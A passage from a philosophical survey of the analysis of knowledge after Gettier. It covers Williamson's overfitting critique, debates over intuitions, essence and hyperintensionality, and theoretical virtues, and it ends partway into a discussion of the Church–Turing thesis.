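The date of a case matters less than whether the author could have adjusted the theory to fit it. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit departs slightly from Newton's predictions. When Einstein derived the discrepancy from general relativity in 1915, physicists rightly took it as strong evidence, because the theory had no free parameter he could have adjusted to produce it. Dharmottara's centuries-old case of the mirage was likewise a fair test for any analyst of the 1960s who had never heard of it. But it was not a very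 severe test for an analysis that already handled Gettier's cases, because it closely resembles them.

A patched analysis can still gain support by passing new tests. If it passes five independent ones, each of which a false analysis would have a 50% chance of passing, the odds that it is true rise 32-fold, regardless of how it was developed. The history of the analysis of knowledge since 1963 is largely a record of how amended versions did on new cases.

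### The analyses that followed Gettier

Michael Clark proposed in 1963, within months of Gettier's paper, that a person who knows something must have only true grounds for it. Like the clause about false inferences, this requirement excludes Smith but does not obviously exclude James. It is also too narrow. In a story that borrows two characters from Keith Lehrer, a teacher has excellent evidence that two of her students, Mr Nogot and Mr Havit, own Fords, and she concludes that somebody in the class owns a Ford. Nogot has deceived her and does not own one, but Havit does. She seems to know her conclusion, because the evidence about Havit would have been enough by itself, yet one of her grounds is false.

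Goldman's 1967 causal theory excludes James, and it allows that the teacher knows, because Havit's ownership of a Ford helped to produce her evidence. But in 1976 Goldman published a case, which he credited to Carl Ginet, that convinced many philosophers that the theory was too broad. Henry is driving through the country and sees a real barn, which causes his belief in the ordinary way. He doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road, and he would have taken any of them for a barn. The causal theory implies that he knows he is looking at a barn, but most epistemologists judged that he does not.

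In 1969, Lehrer and Thomas Paxson developed a different idea. In its simplest version, a person knows something if no further truth, added to her evidence, would destroy her justification. Philosophers call this a defeasibility theory, and they call a truth that would destroy the justification a defeater. The theory handles all three cases, since Smith would lose his justification if he learned about the job, James if he learned about the robot, and Henry if he learned about the façades.

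Lehrer and Paxson showed that this version excludes too much. A woman sees Tom Grabit, whom she knows well, steal a book from the library. Unknown to her, Tom's mother has said that Tom was far away that day and that his identical twin was in the library. If the woman learned only that the mother had said this, she would lose her justification. But the mother is deluded or lying, and there is no twin. The woman surely knows that Tom took the book.

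So they added a clause under which a truth counts as a defeater only if the person has justification for believing it false. The witness has no view about what Tom's mother said, so the mother's statement no longer counts as a defeater. But the new clause had a loophole. Suppose the witness has a justified but false belief about where she was born. A claim that combines the truth about her birthplace with the fact that the mother made her statement is true, and the witness has justification for thinking it false. Learning it would destroy her justification for believing that Tom took the book. Lehrer and Paxson closed the loophole with another clause, about what follows from the defeater. Their definition of a defeater now had four parts, and it was only one condition in the analysis of knowledge.

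Clark and Goldman each proposed an analysis that fitted the cases they were trying to explain, and each analysis failed on cases that came later or that its author had overlooked. Fitting the verdicts known at publication therefore seems to have been almost no evidence that an analysis was correct, as one would expect from the bottom row of the table.

### Overfitting

Statisticians have a name for fitting known data too closely and then failing on new data, and Williamson (2024), in *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, applies it to philosophy. He set out the comparison in a draft chapter, *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023). Given n measurements of one quantity against another, there is always an equation with n adjustable numbers, or parameters, whose curve passes exactly through every point:

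y = a₁xⁿ⁻¹ + a₂xⁿ⁻² + … + aₙ

Each independent parameter is a degree of freedom, and a curve with enough of them can pass through every measurement. Such a curve fits the mistaken measurements as well as the correct ones, so it is usually wrong about the next measurement. The theorist can then add another parameter, and the new curve may differ greatly from the old one everywhere except at the points already measured.

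The problem can be severe. Suppose a spring stretches one centimetre for every kilogram hung on it. A student tries weights from one to five kilograms and misreads the third, so her results are 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5 centimetres. The five-parameter curve fits them all exactly and predicts that six kilograms will stretch the spring by 16 centimetres. The best straight line, which has only two parameters, fits none of the results exactly but predicts 6.2 centimetres, close to the correct answer of 6. The misreading is also easier to spot against the line than against the curve.

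In philosophy, the clauses that defenders add to an analysis after each counterexample act as extra parameters. Williamson compares the result to Ptolemaic astronomy, in which astronomers added circles upon circles to match new observations of the planets. He sees the usual symptoms of overfitting in the series of revised analyses, which is unstable and fails on new cases.

The comparison requires some of the verdicts to be wrong, and Williamson thinks it would be rash to assume that they are all right. Epistemologists have accumulated scores of thought experiments. If there are sixty, and each verdict independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that a correct analysis matches them all is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent. A heavily patched analysis would match them every time. On these assumptions, learning that a patched analysis has a perfect record should divide the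 odds that it is correct by about 22.

Williamson thinks the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief was already overfitted, so he does not see it as a simple theory that philosophers abandoned over a few bad data points. He reports that, in simple formal models of belief, this analysis implies that a person knows exactly those statements equivalent to "A or B", where A is true and she justifiably believes B. (A truth that she justifiably believes can fill both places.) Gettier's sentence about the Ford and Barcelona has this form, so the problem lies in the structure of the analysis as well as in verdicts about odd cases. Williamson conjectures that there was no correct analysis of knowledge, so overfitting has not caused philosophers to reject one.

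He does not object to every added parameter. Between 1959 and 1963 Saul Kripke added possible worlds to the models that logicians use for necessity and possibility, and the enlarged models soon helped with problems in linguistics, computer science and economics that the addition was not designed to solve. The fourth part of Lehrer and Paxson's definition of a defeater has not obviously helped with any problem beyond those it was designed to solve.

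Modern AI seems to be an exception to the rule, because systems with enormous numbers of parameters predict new cases well. Williamson replies that their makers train them on vast, mostly accurate data and judge them only by their predictions. A system trained on human answers to thought experiments might answer new ones as people would, but it would copy any mistakes that people share, and it would not provide an intelligible theory of knowledge. That is a good reason not to use it as a model for philosophy. Williamson does concede that having many parameters need not ruin prediction when data are plentiful, but philosophers have only dozens of cases.

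### Noise in the verdicts

The experimental philosopher Jonathan Weinberg thinks that similar considerations do put justified true belief back in contention. His motto in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* is "more noise means simpler curves", meaning that the more error we expect in our verdicts, the more evidence we should need before complicating a theory. Weatherson had defended the original analysis on different grounds. Weinberg does not endorse the analysis, but he argues that philosophers are not yet entitled to rule it out.

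He accepts that most people deny knowledge in most Gettier cases. In 2001 he and two colleagues reported signs that the verdict varied between cultures, and he acknowledges that later studies failed to replicate the finding. But he disputes that the verdicts are as firm as philosophers have assumed. Powell and colleagues gave people a story in which a detective "thought" that a suspect was guilty, and later asked them to fill in the verb from memory. When the detective's justified belief was true by luck, nearly half remembered reading "knew". Machery and colleagues found that people were less inclined to deny knowledge in a Gettier case if they had just read about a justified belief that was false. Turri and colleagues found that the verdict depended on how closely the fact that made the belief true resembled the one the believer had in mind. If a nearly identical pen replaces the original,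 many people still say that the owner knows there is a pen there.

Weinberg also reports that experiments have found very little evidence that people in general deny that someone in Henry's position has knowledge. If that is right, many epistemologists rejected Goldman's causal theory because of a judgment that few people outside philosophy share.

This evidence weakens the fake-barn case more than it weakens Gettier's own cases. Fitting a simple curve is a good way to discount scattered errors, such as one student's misreading. Verdicts on Gettier cases vary in strength, but nearly all go the same way. If every student read the third stretch as 4 centimetres, either the spring would really stretch unevenly or all the rulers would share a fault, and a general preference for straight lines could not settle which. Weinberg's best reply is that Gettier cases are rare and peculiar. We seldom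 know how other people reached their beliefs, so our ability to recognise knowledge may never have had to handle such cases, and a shared fault there would not be surprising.

Williamson argues that anyone who blames the verdicts on Gettier cases on a heuristic, a quick and fallible mental shortcut, should do more than raise the possibility. They should identify the heuristic, find independent evidence that people use it, and show that it leads people to deny knowledge in these cases. They should also explain why "know" refers to justified true belief even though people do not use the word that way. Williamson is not aware of any promising attempt to do this.

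Williamson's own position has met a related complaint. He had long held that a person's evidence is what the person knows, so nothing false can be evidence. Greco (2025), reviewing *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, noted a tension between that view and the new book, in which philosophers work from "data" that may be false. Greco described the change as partly one of emphasis. A reader commenting under Leiter's blog post *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* (2025) thought this too mild, and objected that the distinction between data and evidence plays no real part in science or everyday life. Another reader argued that when competent speakers use a word in a stable and widespread way, a theory of its meaning should predict that use instead of dismissing it as a mistake. This second objection is more serious for the analysis of knowledge, at least if the analysis is meant to capture what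 "know" means. The reader who raised it was less sure that it applies to metaphysics, where the people giving the verdicts often have a stake in the theory.

### Can anyone count the degrees of freedom?

We could assess the charge of overfitting more easily if we could count the adjustable parts of an analysis. Williamson admits that in most of philosophy we cannot, because too much depends on arbitrary choices about what to count. "Knowledge is undefeated justified true belief" has four conditions if we count "undefeated" as one, and several more if we write out Lehrer and Paxson's definition of it. As with "grue", a change of vocabulary can make a complicated condition look simple.

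The number of parameters in a model is not fully objective, even in mathematics. Two numbers can be packed into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.135 and 0.246 become 0.123456, and a model with two parameters becomes a model with one. Williamson therefore treats the number of parameters as a rough sign of how easily a theory could have accommodated whatever data came along. *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, a special issue of the philosophy journal *Argumenta*, asked contributors whether formal models could make this notion precise.

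Formal models can sometimes at least make the extra freedom visible. In *Biting Bullets*, Greco represents a person's beliefs about the roll of a die by six possibilities. When she learns that the result is prime, 1, 4 and 6 drop out, and the model implies how she should now bet. To allow for someone who does not know which numbers are prime, we can double the list, so that it includes a possibility in which the die lands on 4 and 4 is prime. The new model accommodates her ignorance, but it no longer implies how her bets will change, so whoever uses it has to specify that separately.

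Even in formal work, theorists disagree about what counts as a degree of freedom. Kit Fine's theory of meaning specifies separately what makes a sentence true and what makes it false, and Williamson counts this separation as an extra degree of freedom. In *Comments on Timothy Williamson’s ‘Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy’*, Fine (2026) replies that a fixed relation of exclusion can connect the two, as a patch's being red excludes its being green. He compares this relation to the speed of light, a constant that nobody can adjust. He adds that Williamson's preferred theory needs its own constant, the set of all possible worlds, and that the choice of this set affects which statements are necessary. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson (2026) answers that people who don't know a constant's value can still change their hypotheses about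 it to fit awkward data. He also says that overfitting comes in degrees and that Fine's theory is far from the worst case. Williamson's reply seems right, but it makes the number of degrees of freedom depend partly on what theorists would allow themselves to change, which nobody can determine from the theory alone.

Philosophers could test an analysis for overfitting without counting its clauses. Greco mentions that statisticians routinely divide their data, fit a model to one part and try it on the rest. Philosophers could similarly fix the wording of an analysis, ask people who have not seen it to invent cases, and collect verdicts on those cases from others who have not seen it either. An analysis that had merely been fitted to the old verdicts would probably do badly on the new cases, however few clauses it appeared to have.

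## What explanation and unification add

New cases can help us choose between two analyses only if the analyses differ on some possible case, and some pairs never do. Consider closed figures whose sides are straight and don't cross. One geometer might define a triangle as such a figure with three sides, and another as such a figure with three angles. These figures always have as many angles as sides, so any counterexample to one definition would also be a counterexample to the other.

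Philosophers call definitions that agree on every possible case necessarily equivalent. The definition of knowledge with an exception for Phobos is not necessarily equivalent to the original, because the two could disagree about a case set on Phobos. When definitions are necessarily equivalent, even checking every possible case would not favor one over the other. The "identical rivals" response is most plausible for these definitions, since "three-sided" and "three-angled" may describe the same property. But for some other pairs, the choice of description seems to matter a great deal.

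### Euthyphro's definition

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, the title character tells Socrates that the pious is what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. He could instead have looked for a pious act that some god hates.

Euthyphro replies that the gods love pious acts because they are pious. Socrates points out that an act is god-loved because the gods love it. So an act's piety explains the gods' love, and their love explains its being god-loved. If being pious were the same as being god-loved, an act's being god-loved would both explain the gods' love and result from it. Socrates concludes that Euthyphro has mentioned something that happens to pious acts without explaining what piety is.

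Suppose that the gods cannot make mistakes about piety. In every possible case they love all the pious acts and no others, so Euthyphro's definition has no counterexamples. The definition is still wrong if Socrates is right that the gods love these acts because they are pious, but it is right if the gods' love makes them pious, even though the gods love the same acts in both cases.

Socrates has not produced a case that the definition misclassifies, and a refutational signal registers only such cases. His point could be called a different kind of counterexample, since the definition conflicts with a judgement about what explains what, but philosophers disagree far more about such judgements than about whether Smith has knowledge.

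### What a thing is, and what it must be

In *Essence and modality* (1994), Kit Fine argued against the view that a thing's essential properties, the ones that make it what it is, are just the properties it could not exist without. On the usual account of sets, the set whose only member is Socrates exists whenever he does, and he can't fail to belong to it. The view Fine rejected therefore implies that belonging to this set is part of what Socrates is.

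Fine thought it plainly wrong that belonging to the set {Socrates} is part of Socrates's nature, because nothing in his nature requires that there be any sets. But having Socrates as a member is part of what {Socrates} is. Neither can exist without the other, but only the set's nature depends on the other. Similarly, Socrates is necessarily distinct from the Eiffel Tower, but this is not part of what he is. Fine compared his notion of essence to a sieve that does the same job as necessity but with a finer mesh.

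If he is right, an analysis can hold in every possible case and still fail to state what knowledge is. This would explain what was wrong with adding "two plus two is four" to an account of knowledge, since the arithmetic is as irrelevant to knowledge as the Eiffel Tower is to Socrates.

The opposing view, intensionalism, is that properties which coincide in every possible case are the same property. Williamson defended it in *Essences, Heuristics, and Metaphysical Illusions* (2025) by arguing that judgements like Fine's are unreliable. His main example is the number 8. We naturally think of the whole numbers as built up from 0 by adding 1, so that 8 comes from 7 and 9 from 8. That makes it seem essential to 8 that it is 7 + 1, but not that it is 9 − 1.

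But 7 + 1 and 9 − 1 are the same number. If each contributes only that number to a sentence, exchanging the expressions can't turn a truth into a falsehood. It is trivially essential to 8 that it is 8, so it is also essential to 8 that it is 9 − 1, however odd this sounds.

Williamson suggests that people judge such statements with a quick filter for relevance. To decide whether something is essential to 8, they ask whether it would help answer the question "What is 8?", and reject it if it mentions anything that looks irrelevant, such as 9. People using the same filter would reject the statement about Socrates because it mentions a set. Williamson argues that we should not trust Fine's judgement about Socrates, since it apparently comes from a way of thinking that has misled us about numbers, but he doesn't claim to have proved the judgement false.

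Williamson gives a similar diagnosis of "because". If someone asks why a square with sides of 17 metres has an area of 289 square metres, "because 17² = 289" is a good answer and "because 17² = 17²" is a useless one. Yet "289" and "17²" stand for the same number, so he thinks people reject the useless answer as false when it is only unhelpful. The same reasoning would apply to Euthyphro. If piety and being god-loved coincide in every possible case, then on Williamson's view they are a single property, and Socrates's question shows only that one order of words is more enlightening.

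Fine (2025), in *Reply to Timothy Williamson*, asked whether an error about numbers would extend to Socrates. In a passage that Williamson quotes in his *Afterword*, Fine proposes removing any distracting words by letting x be Socrates and y be the set. Having x as a member still seems to be part of what y is, whereas membership in y does not seem to be part of what x is. Williamson replies that nobody can judge this without remembering what x and y are, so the filter will work as before. He may be right, but he had described the filter as operating on the surface of language. If it still operates without those words, it is responding to something about Socrates and the set, and is harder to dismiss as superficial.

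Fine also questioned Williamson's assumption about what "7 + 1" and "9 − 1" contribute to a sentence. 3:16 AM's *Does Williamson Trump Fine?* explains Fine's reply that "8 = 7 + 1" may be directly about 8 and 7, while "8 = 9 − 1" is about 8 and 9, and that what is essential to a thing may depend on such differences. Williamson has a good answer, which is that if 5 − 3 involves the number 5 and 2 does not, then 5 − 3 and 2 differ in some respect and so are apparently not the same number. A theory that comes close to implying that 5 − 3 is not 2 needs repair.

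Fine gave a simpler argument when he debated Williamson in Oxford in March 2026 (Fine and Williamson 2026, *A Debate on Hyperintensionalism*). A boy called Johnny has ice cream in exactly the same possible cases as he has "ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate". But permission to do one thing or another normally allows either. So if Johnny could exchange these descriptions, permission to have ice cream would also give him permission to have chocolate. Fine explains that one kind of fact makes the shorter description true, while either of two kinds can make the longer one true. He was prepared to grant, for the sake of argument, that facts which must occur together are the same fact. A language that describes such facts could still distinguish between necessarily equivalent sentences.

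Johnny's case is good evidence that equivalent descriptions can behave differently in ordinary speech, but weaker evidence about the nature of piety or knowledge. On both Fine's view and Williamson's, a record of verdicts cannot decide between necessarily equivalent definitions. If Fine is right, at most one of the definitions may state what the thing is, and we cannot tell which from any list of cases. If Williamson is right, the definitions describe the same property, but one may still be much more useful to someone trying to understand it, as he accepts in the case of 17² = 289.

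### Circular survivors and the paradox of analysis

"Knowledge is the state a knower is in" has no possible counterexamples, but it explains nothing to anyone who doesn't already understand "knower". If we judged analyses only by whether they have counterexamples, we would have to count this one as a complete success.

Other circles are harder to spot than this one. Someone could defend the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief by setting the standard for "justified" so high that only beliefs that amount to knowledge meet it. Smith's belief about the coins would then be unjustified, and Gettier's cases would no longer be counterexamples. Williamson accepts that justified true belief may be necessary and sufficient for knowledge on a demanding enough standard, but he denies that this rescues the analysis. The analysis was supposed to explain knowledge in terms of a kind of justification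 that false beliefs can also have, and if only true beliefs can be justified, the separate requirement of truth is redundant.

A rule against using "know" in the definition would exclude the most obviously circular analyses of knowledge, but it would be a standard beyond surviving counterexamples. It would also miss analyses that are circular because of what their other words mean. If a person's evidence is what the person knows, as Williamson holds, any analysis of knowledge in terms of evidence is circular, even if it never uses the word "know".

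The paradox of analysis, which C. H. Langford set out in 1942, is an argument that every correct analysis is as uninformative as a circular one. If an analysis is correct, the phrases on its two sides express the same concept. They then differ only in wording, so the analysis is trivial.

One reply is that philosophers analyse things, not concepts. Gold is the element with atomic number 79, but people had the concept of gold for thousands of years before anyone had the concept of atomic number. In the same way, a philosopher might discover what knowledge is without merely repeating what "knowledge" means. This reply seems fair for gold, where chemists had samples to examine. But philosophers who say they are analysing knowledge itself still mostly examine imagined cases, and Williamson notes that their analyses have done no better than the earlier ones.

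Another reply is that people can understand two descriptions without noticing that they are equivalent. Someone may understand both "17²" and "289" and still have to do the multiplication to see that they are equal. A short analysis of knowledge might be informative in this way. Williamson thinks that long ones face a further difficulty, because ordinary speakers apply "know" quickly and easily, whereas checking a case against a page of conditions is like applying a complicated statute. If speakers use those conditions in their thinking, it is unclear how they apply the word so quickly. If they don't, it is unclear in what sense the conditions analyse the concept they think with. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to the paradox, but any solution has to explain how correct analyses can differ in what they teach us even though they all fit every case.

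### What unification means

An analysis can teach us something by connecting facts that seemed separate. The philosopher Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that this is how science produces understanding. Physicists once had separate laws stating that doubling the pressure on a gas halves its volume if the temperature stays the same, and that lighter gases spread faster than heavier ones. The theory that gases consist of moving molecules explained both. The behaviour of molecules may be as puzzling as the behaviour of gases, but physicists now had fewer independent facts to accept without explanation.

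It is hard to say what counts as one fact, since anyone can join two unrelated laws with "and" and call the result one law. In 1981, Philip Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument instead. On his account, a theory unifies a subject when it lets us derive many conclusions by reusing a few patterns. He added that the patterns must be stringent, meaning that they restrict what we can derive. Otherwise one pattern would be enough for everything: "God wants this to be so, and whatever God wants is so, therefore it is so." Like Adler's psychology, that pattern would fit any outcome.

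For an analysis of knowledge, the facts to unify would include the following.

- **Action.** In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates observes that a guide with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get travellers there as well as a guide who knows the way. But true opinions tend to run away unless something ties them down.
- **Assertion.** "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds wrong even when both halves are true. If a person says simply that it is raining, "How do you know?" is a fair challenge, although they never said that they knew.
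- **Testimony.** If the station clerk knows that the last train has gone, Ana can come to know it by believing him. If he is guessing, she can't, even if he guesses right.

Suppose that knowledge is true belief formed in a way that would not easily have led the person astray. This single condition helps to explain three facts. A guide who learned the road in such a way can rely on the same method for the next journey, while a lucky guesser will sooner or later take a wrong turn. When Ana believes a clerk who knows, she also forms her belief in a way that would not easily have misled her. And because people depend heavily on one another's assertions, they have good reason to disapprove of those who assert what they don't know.

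This sketch leaves "easily" unexplained, and its condition implies that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn, which many people outside philosophy seem not to accept. But it illustrates a merit that a record of verdicts would leave out. A complete list of every possible case, each with the correct verdict beside it, would have no counterexamples but unify nothing. Weatherson denies that a mere list of our judgements is a theory.

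Knowledge might also play this unifying role without having an analysis. Williamson has proposed that people should assert only what they know, and that knowing is the most general state of mind that a person can have only towards truths. As Weatherson points out, either proposal would connect knowledge with other important things without dividing it into parts. So if facts about assertion and testimony fit together once we bring in knowledge, this may be evidence that knowledge is important rather than that any particular analysis of it is right.

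### Overruling the verdicts

Weatherson argues that a simple, systematic theory can be correct even if it conflicts with verdicts that nearly everyone accepts. He thus gives unity and simplicity a larger role than choosing among analyses that already fit the verdicts. An analysis that survives all counterexamples agrees with every verdict, including any mistaken ones, so on his view a correct analysis need not survive them.

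Weatherson observes that moral philosophers already work this way. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that does the most good overall, which implies that punishing an innocent person could sometimes be right. Most people think that it would be wrong, and this counts against utilitarianism, but moral philosophers rarely treat it as an immediate refutation. Epistemologists do treat Gettier's cases as immediate refutations, and Weatherson thinks that the epistemologists are usually the ones making the mistake.

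Weatherson's argument relies on a theory of meaning that he takes largely from the philosopher David Lewis. On this theory, a word refers to whichever property has the best balance of fitting how people use the word and being natural, which means roughly being simple and theoretically important. The ancients called whales fish. According to Weatherson, they meant the same thing by the word as we do and said something false, because the natural property nearest to their use of the word excludes whales.

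The natural property that best matches our use of a word may still match it poorly. Weatherson takes the long failure to repair the analysis of knowledge as a sign that no natural property closely matches our use of "know". If justified true belief is the closest match, "know" refers to it. Smith, in Gettier's example, would then know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, and nearly everyone who has read Gettier's paper would be wrong to deny it.

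Weatherson thinks that people who now say that Smith knows could be disagreeing with others about the facts rather than changing the meaning of "know". He uses an example from Robert Cummins. If a child complains that it isn't fair for girls to get as much as boys, we suspect that the child understands the word "fair" but has bad politics. If the child says that it is fair that dreams are purple, we suspect that the child doesn't understand the word. An unusual use of a word therefore sometimes comes from a disagreement about the facts and sometimes from an unusual meaning. Weatherson still describes the truth of the original analysis as only possible and "perhaps not likely".

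### Is justified true belief a natural category?

If Weatherson is right, something has misled nearly everyone about Gettier's cases. His model of a good explanation for such a mistake is Paul Grice's account of the word "voluntary". Gilbert Ryle had thought that scratching one's head was neither voluntary nor involuntary, because it sounds odd to call it either. Grice explained the oddness by pointing out that people seldom call an act voluntary unless something about it is questionable. Head-scratching may therefore be voluntary even though nobody would normally call it that.

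Williamson asks for evidence of a heuristic behind the verdicts, which is in effect asking for an explanation as good as Grice's. He also demands a reason to think that "know" refers to justified true belief despite how people use it. Weatherson's theory of meaning provides one, but only if justified true belief is a natural category, and Williamson argues from formal models that it is not.

In a small example of these models, Ana's train is leaving from one of six platforms. The departure board, which is usually right, shows platform 5, but the train is leaving from platform 6. Ana justifiably believes that it is leaving from platform 5, and the model assumes that she justifiably believes everything that follows from this. A statement about the platform can allow or exclude each of the six, so there are 2^6 = 64 possible statements. Ana believes the 32 that allow platform 5. The 16 of these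 that also allow platform 6 are true, so on the analysis she knows all 16, including that the platform number is higher than 4 and that it isn't 3.

All 16 statements follow from "the train is leaving from platform 5 or platform 6". The 5 comes from the board's mistake and the 6 from the facts, and the two are unrelated. Williamson found this same "A or B" structure in the analysis. He concludes that the analysis makes knowledge an artificial category, which the word "know" is unlikely to refer to.

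A defender could deny that Ana justifiably believes everything that follows from her belief. Williamson agrees that some of the models' assumptions may be unrealistic, but he doubts that an analysis that behaves so awkwardly in a simple model would do much better in a complicated one. A different objection to his argument is that "or" statements also turn up in categories that seem respectable, such as shared belief. If Ana and Ben each believe whatever follows from their beliefs, then the things they both believe are exactly the "or" statements that join something Ana believes to something Ben believes. So Williamson's conclusion depends on his further claim that truth and justified belief, as this analysis combines them, have no fruitful connection.

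Peter Klein made a related objection to Weatherson in conversation. Some beliefs are justified in a way that depends on their being true, as when Ana watches the train leave. In others, such as Smith's, truth and justification coincide by luck. If justified true belief is just a mixture of these two kinds, it isn't natural, and Weatherson loses his reason for overruling the verdicts. Weatherson found this argument compelling at first. But a tile can also be red and square by design or by accident, and this doesn't make "red and square" a mere mixture of two kinds. Klein's objection works only if the difference between luck and a proper connection matters to the theory of knowledge, and a defender of the original analysis may suspect that it seems to matter only because of the verdicts in dispute.

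Williamson's strongest objection concerns what knowledge explains. We understand what a dog or a small child does partly by considering what it knows, such as where the food is or where its mother has gone. Asking whether the dog's belief is justified seems beside the point, because a dog is not responsible for its beliefs as an adult person is. If knowledge required this sort of justification, it would lose its connection with many of the actions it explains best. This objection uses Weatherson's own standard, because it implies that the original analysis is less unified with the rest of what we believe than its brevity suggests.

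### Do simplicity and unity indicate truth?

Weatherson and Williamson disagree about justified true belief, but both assume that a simpler and more unified theory is more likely to be correct. Philosophers call simplicity and unity theoretical virtues. In *Troubles with Theoretical Virtues*, Bueno and Shalkowski (2019) argue that we have no independent reason to think these virtues lead to truth in metaphysics, the study of what there is and what it is like at the most general level.

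They present a dilemma. If a virtue is internal to a theory, as elegance is, it can't guarantee that the theory is true, because truth also depends on the world. If it isn't internal, we have to examine the world to find out whether a theory has it, but the virtues were supposed to help when such examination had not settled the question. They add that it would be circular to defend the virtues by pointing out how simple and elegant the world would be if the virtues led to truth.

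The point about guarantees is too strong. A witness's story is more credible when it is internally consistent, even though consistency doesn't guarantee that it is true. But we know this because people have checked many witnesses' stories against other evidence. The real difficulty is that nobody has checked a collection of metaphysical theories in this way.

The same difficulty affects verdicts on cases, so a philosopher who relies on counterexamples alone has no advantage. Weatherson reports another of Cummins's arguments, that astronomers were entitled to trust Galileo's telescope only because they could point it at distant mountains on Earth and then go and look at them. No comparable test exists for our intuitions about Smith. Ernest Sosa replied that we can't test perception as a whole either, and that an argument like this would lead to scepticism about everything. If that reply justifies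 relying on verdicts, it may partly justify relying on simplicity as well.

Bueno and Shalkowski also argue that theoretical virtues would have misled astronomers. Ptolemy's system, with the Earth at rest, fitted the accepted physics of its time and accounted for the planets in detail. When Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the Earth moves, there was no physics of a moving Earth, and he had trouble explaining why a dropped stone lands at one's feet. An astronomer who valued unity above all would have stayed with Ptolemy. This is a good warning against treating unity as decisive at any particular moment, but it doesn't show that unity is worthless as evidence, since Newton later brought the motions of stones and planets under the same laws. Williamson, moreover, likened overfitted analyses to Ptolemy's system, with its added circles, so whether a theory looks virtuous depends heavily on which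 of its features we consider.

The danger of overfitting gives us a reason to prefer simple theories even if the world isn't simple. Sider (2016), in *On Williamson and Simplicity in Modal Logic*, objected that another of Williamson's arguments from simplicity, about the logic of necessity, assumes that necessity is fundamental. If simplicity counted only in theories of what is fundamental, it would be no guide to the nature of knowledge, which presumably depends on facts about brains and their surroundings. Williamson replies that geologists, biologists and economists also avoid unnecessary complications, and that even detectives prefer simple explanations.

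He seems right about scientific practice, but his defence works only where theories make different predictions. We could use it to prefer a short definition of knowledge to a patched one, because the two will give different verdicts on new cases. It doesn't help us choose between "three-sided" and "three-angled" as definitions of a triangle, or settle whether the gods' love explains piety, because the competing answers make the same predictions.

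Weatherson's theory of meaning would support simplicity in a different way. If words tend to refer to natural properties, a simple analysis is more likely to be correct because of how reference works, even if the world as a whole is untidy. This answers Bueno and Shalkowski more directly than an appeal to elegance does. Weatherson's evidence for the theory is that it explains how a whole community can be wrong about its own words, as the ancients were about whales, and why some disputes are about facts and others only about meaning. This evidence supports the theory, but partly because the theory unifies these facts, so a critic who distrusts unification will not find the support entirely independent.

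Tulodziecki thinks that both sides in this debate give truth too much importance. She argues that theoretical virtues can have epistemic value without making a theory more likely to be true, but only if they help scientists achieve a current aim of their inquiry. She also denies that virtues could break ties as a general rule, even if they did lead to truth, because serious rivals in science all have them. A virtue can settle a particular dispute, but we can tell whether it does only from the history of that dispute.

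Tulodziecki's account is about science, but it fits the rival analyses of knowledge well. Goldman's causal theory connects knowledge with perception and memory, and the defeasibility theory connects it with evidence and argument, so comparing lists of virtues is unlikely to settle which is better. Someone who wants to understand why Ana can learn from a clerk but not from a fortune-teller has good reason to prefer an analysis that explains the difference. On an account like Tulodziecki's, that reason can be epistemic even if it doesn't make the analysis more likely to be true. An analyst who hoped to find out what knowledge is would also need a reason to think the analysis is true.

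## Computability, an analysis accepted for more than its survival

Logicians think they have a reason of this kind for one analysis, that of what a person can calculate by following fixed rules. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed versions of it in 1936, and nearly all logicians accept it. No one has found a successful counterexample in ninety years. But Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time, accepted the analysis for a different reason. He rejected Church's version and then accepted Turing's, although the two are provably equivalent.

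### What a clerk can calculate

When Turing wrote his paper, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. These clerks used what logicians call effective methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an effective method consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives the right result after finitely many steps, requires only pencil and paper, and demands no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication is an example. A method can be effective however much time or paper it needs, even if it would take a clerk a million years.

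Mathematicians had used effective methods for centuries without defining them. In the 1920s David Hilbert made famous the problem of finding an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic, the basic logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", is provable. Someone who found such a method could present it without defining effective methods in general. Proving that there isn't one requires a definition, because the proof has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has invented.

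In *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, Church (1936) proposed that the effectively calculable functions are the recursive ones. Roughly, a function is recursive if all its values follow by substitution from a finite list of equations. For example, 0! = 1 and (n + 1)! = (n + 1) × n! determine every factorial. Church gave a second definition, λ-definability, which uses a different kind of substitution, and he and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the two definitions cover the same functions. In *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, Church (1936) then used his definition to show that the method Hilbert wanted does not exist.

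In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing reached the same result with an imaginary machine. A Turing machine has a paper tape divided into squares and a scanner that is always in one of finitely many states. At each step, the scanner's state and the symbol in the square it is scanning determine what it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing's thesis was that such a machine can compute anything a clerk can calculate by an effective method.

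Turing proved that his machines compute exactly the functions Church had picked out, so logicians usually speak of a single Church–Turing thesis. It is easy to show that every function a Turing machine computes is effectively calculable, because a clerk can work through the machine's program by hand. The hard part of the thesis is the converse, that a Turing machine can compute every effectively calculable function. A counterexample would be a function that a clerk could calculate but no Turing machine could compute.

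### The record and the agreement

In 1952 Kleene surveyed the evidence for the thesis. Some of the evidence was that the thesis had survived testing. Every effectively calculable function that anyone had examined was computable by a Turing machine, and every known way of making new calculable functions from old ones had a counterpart for machines.

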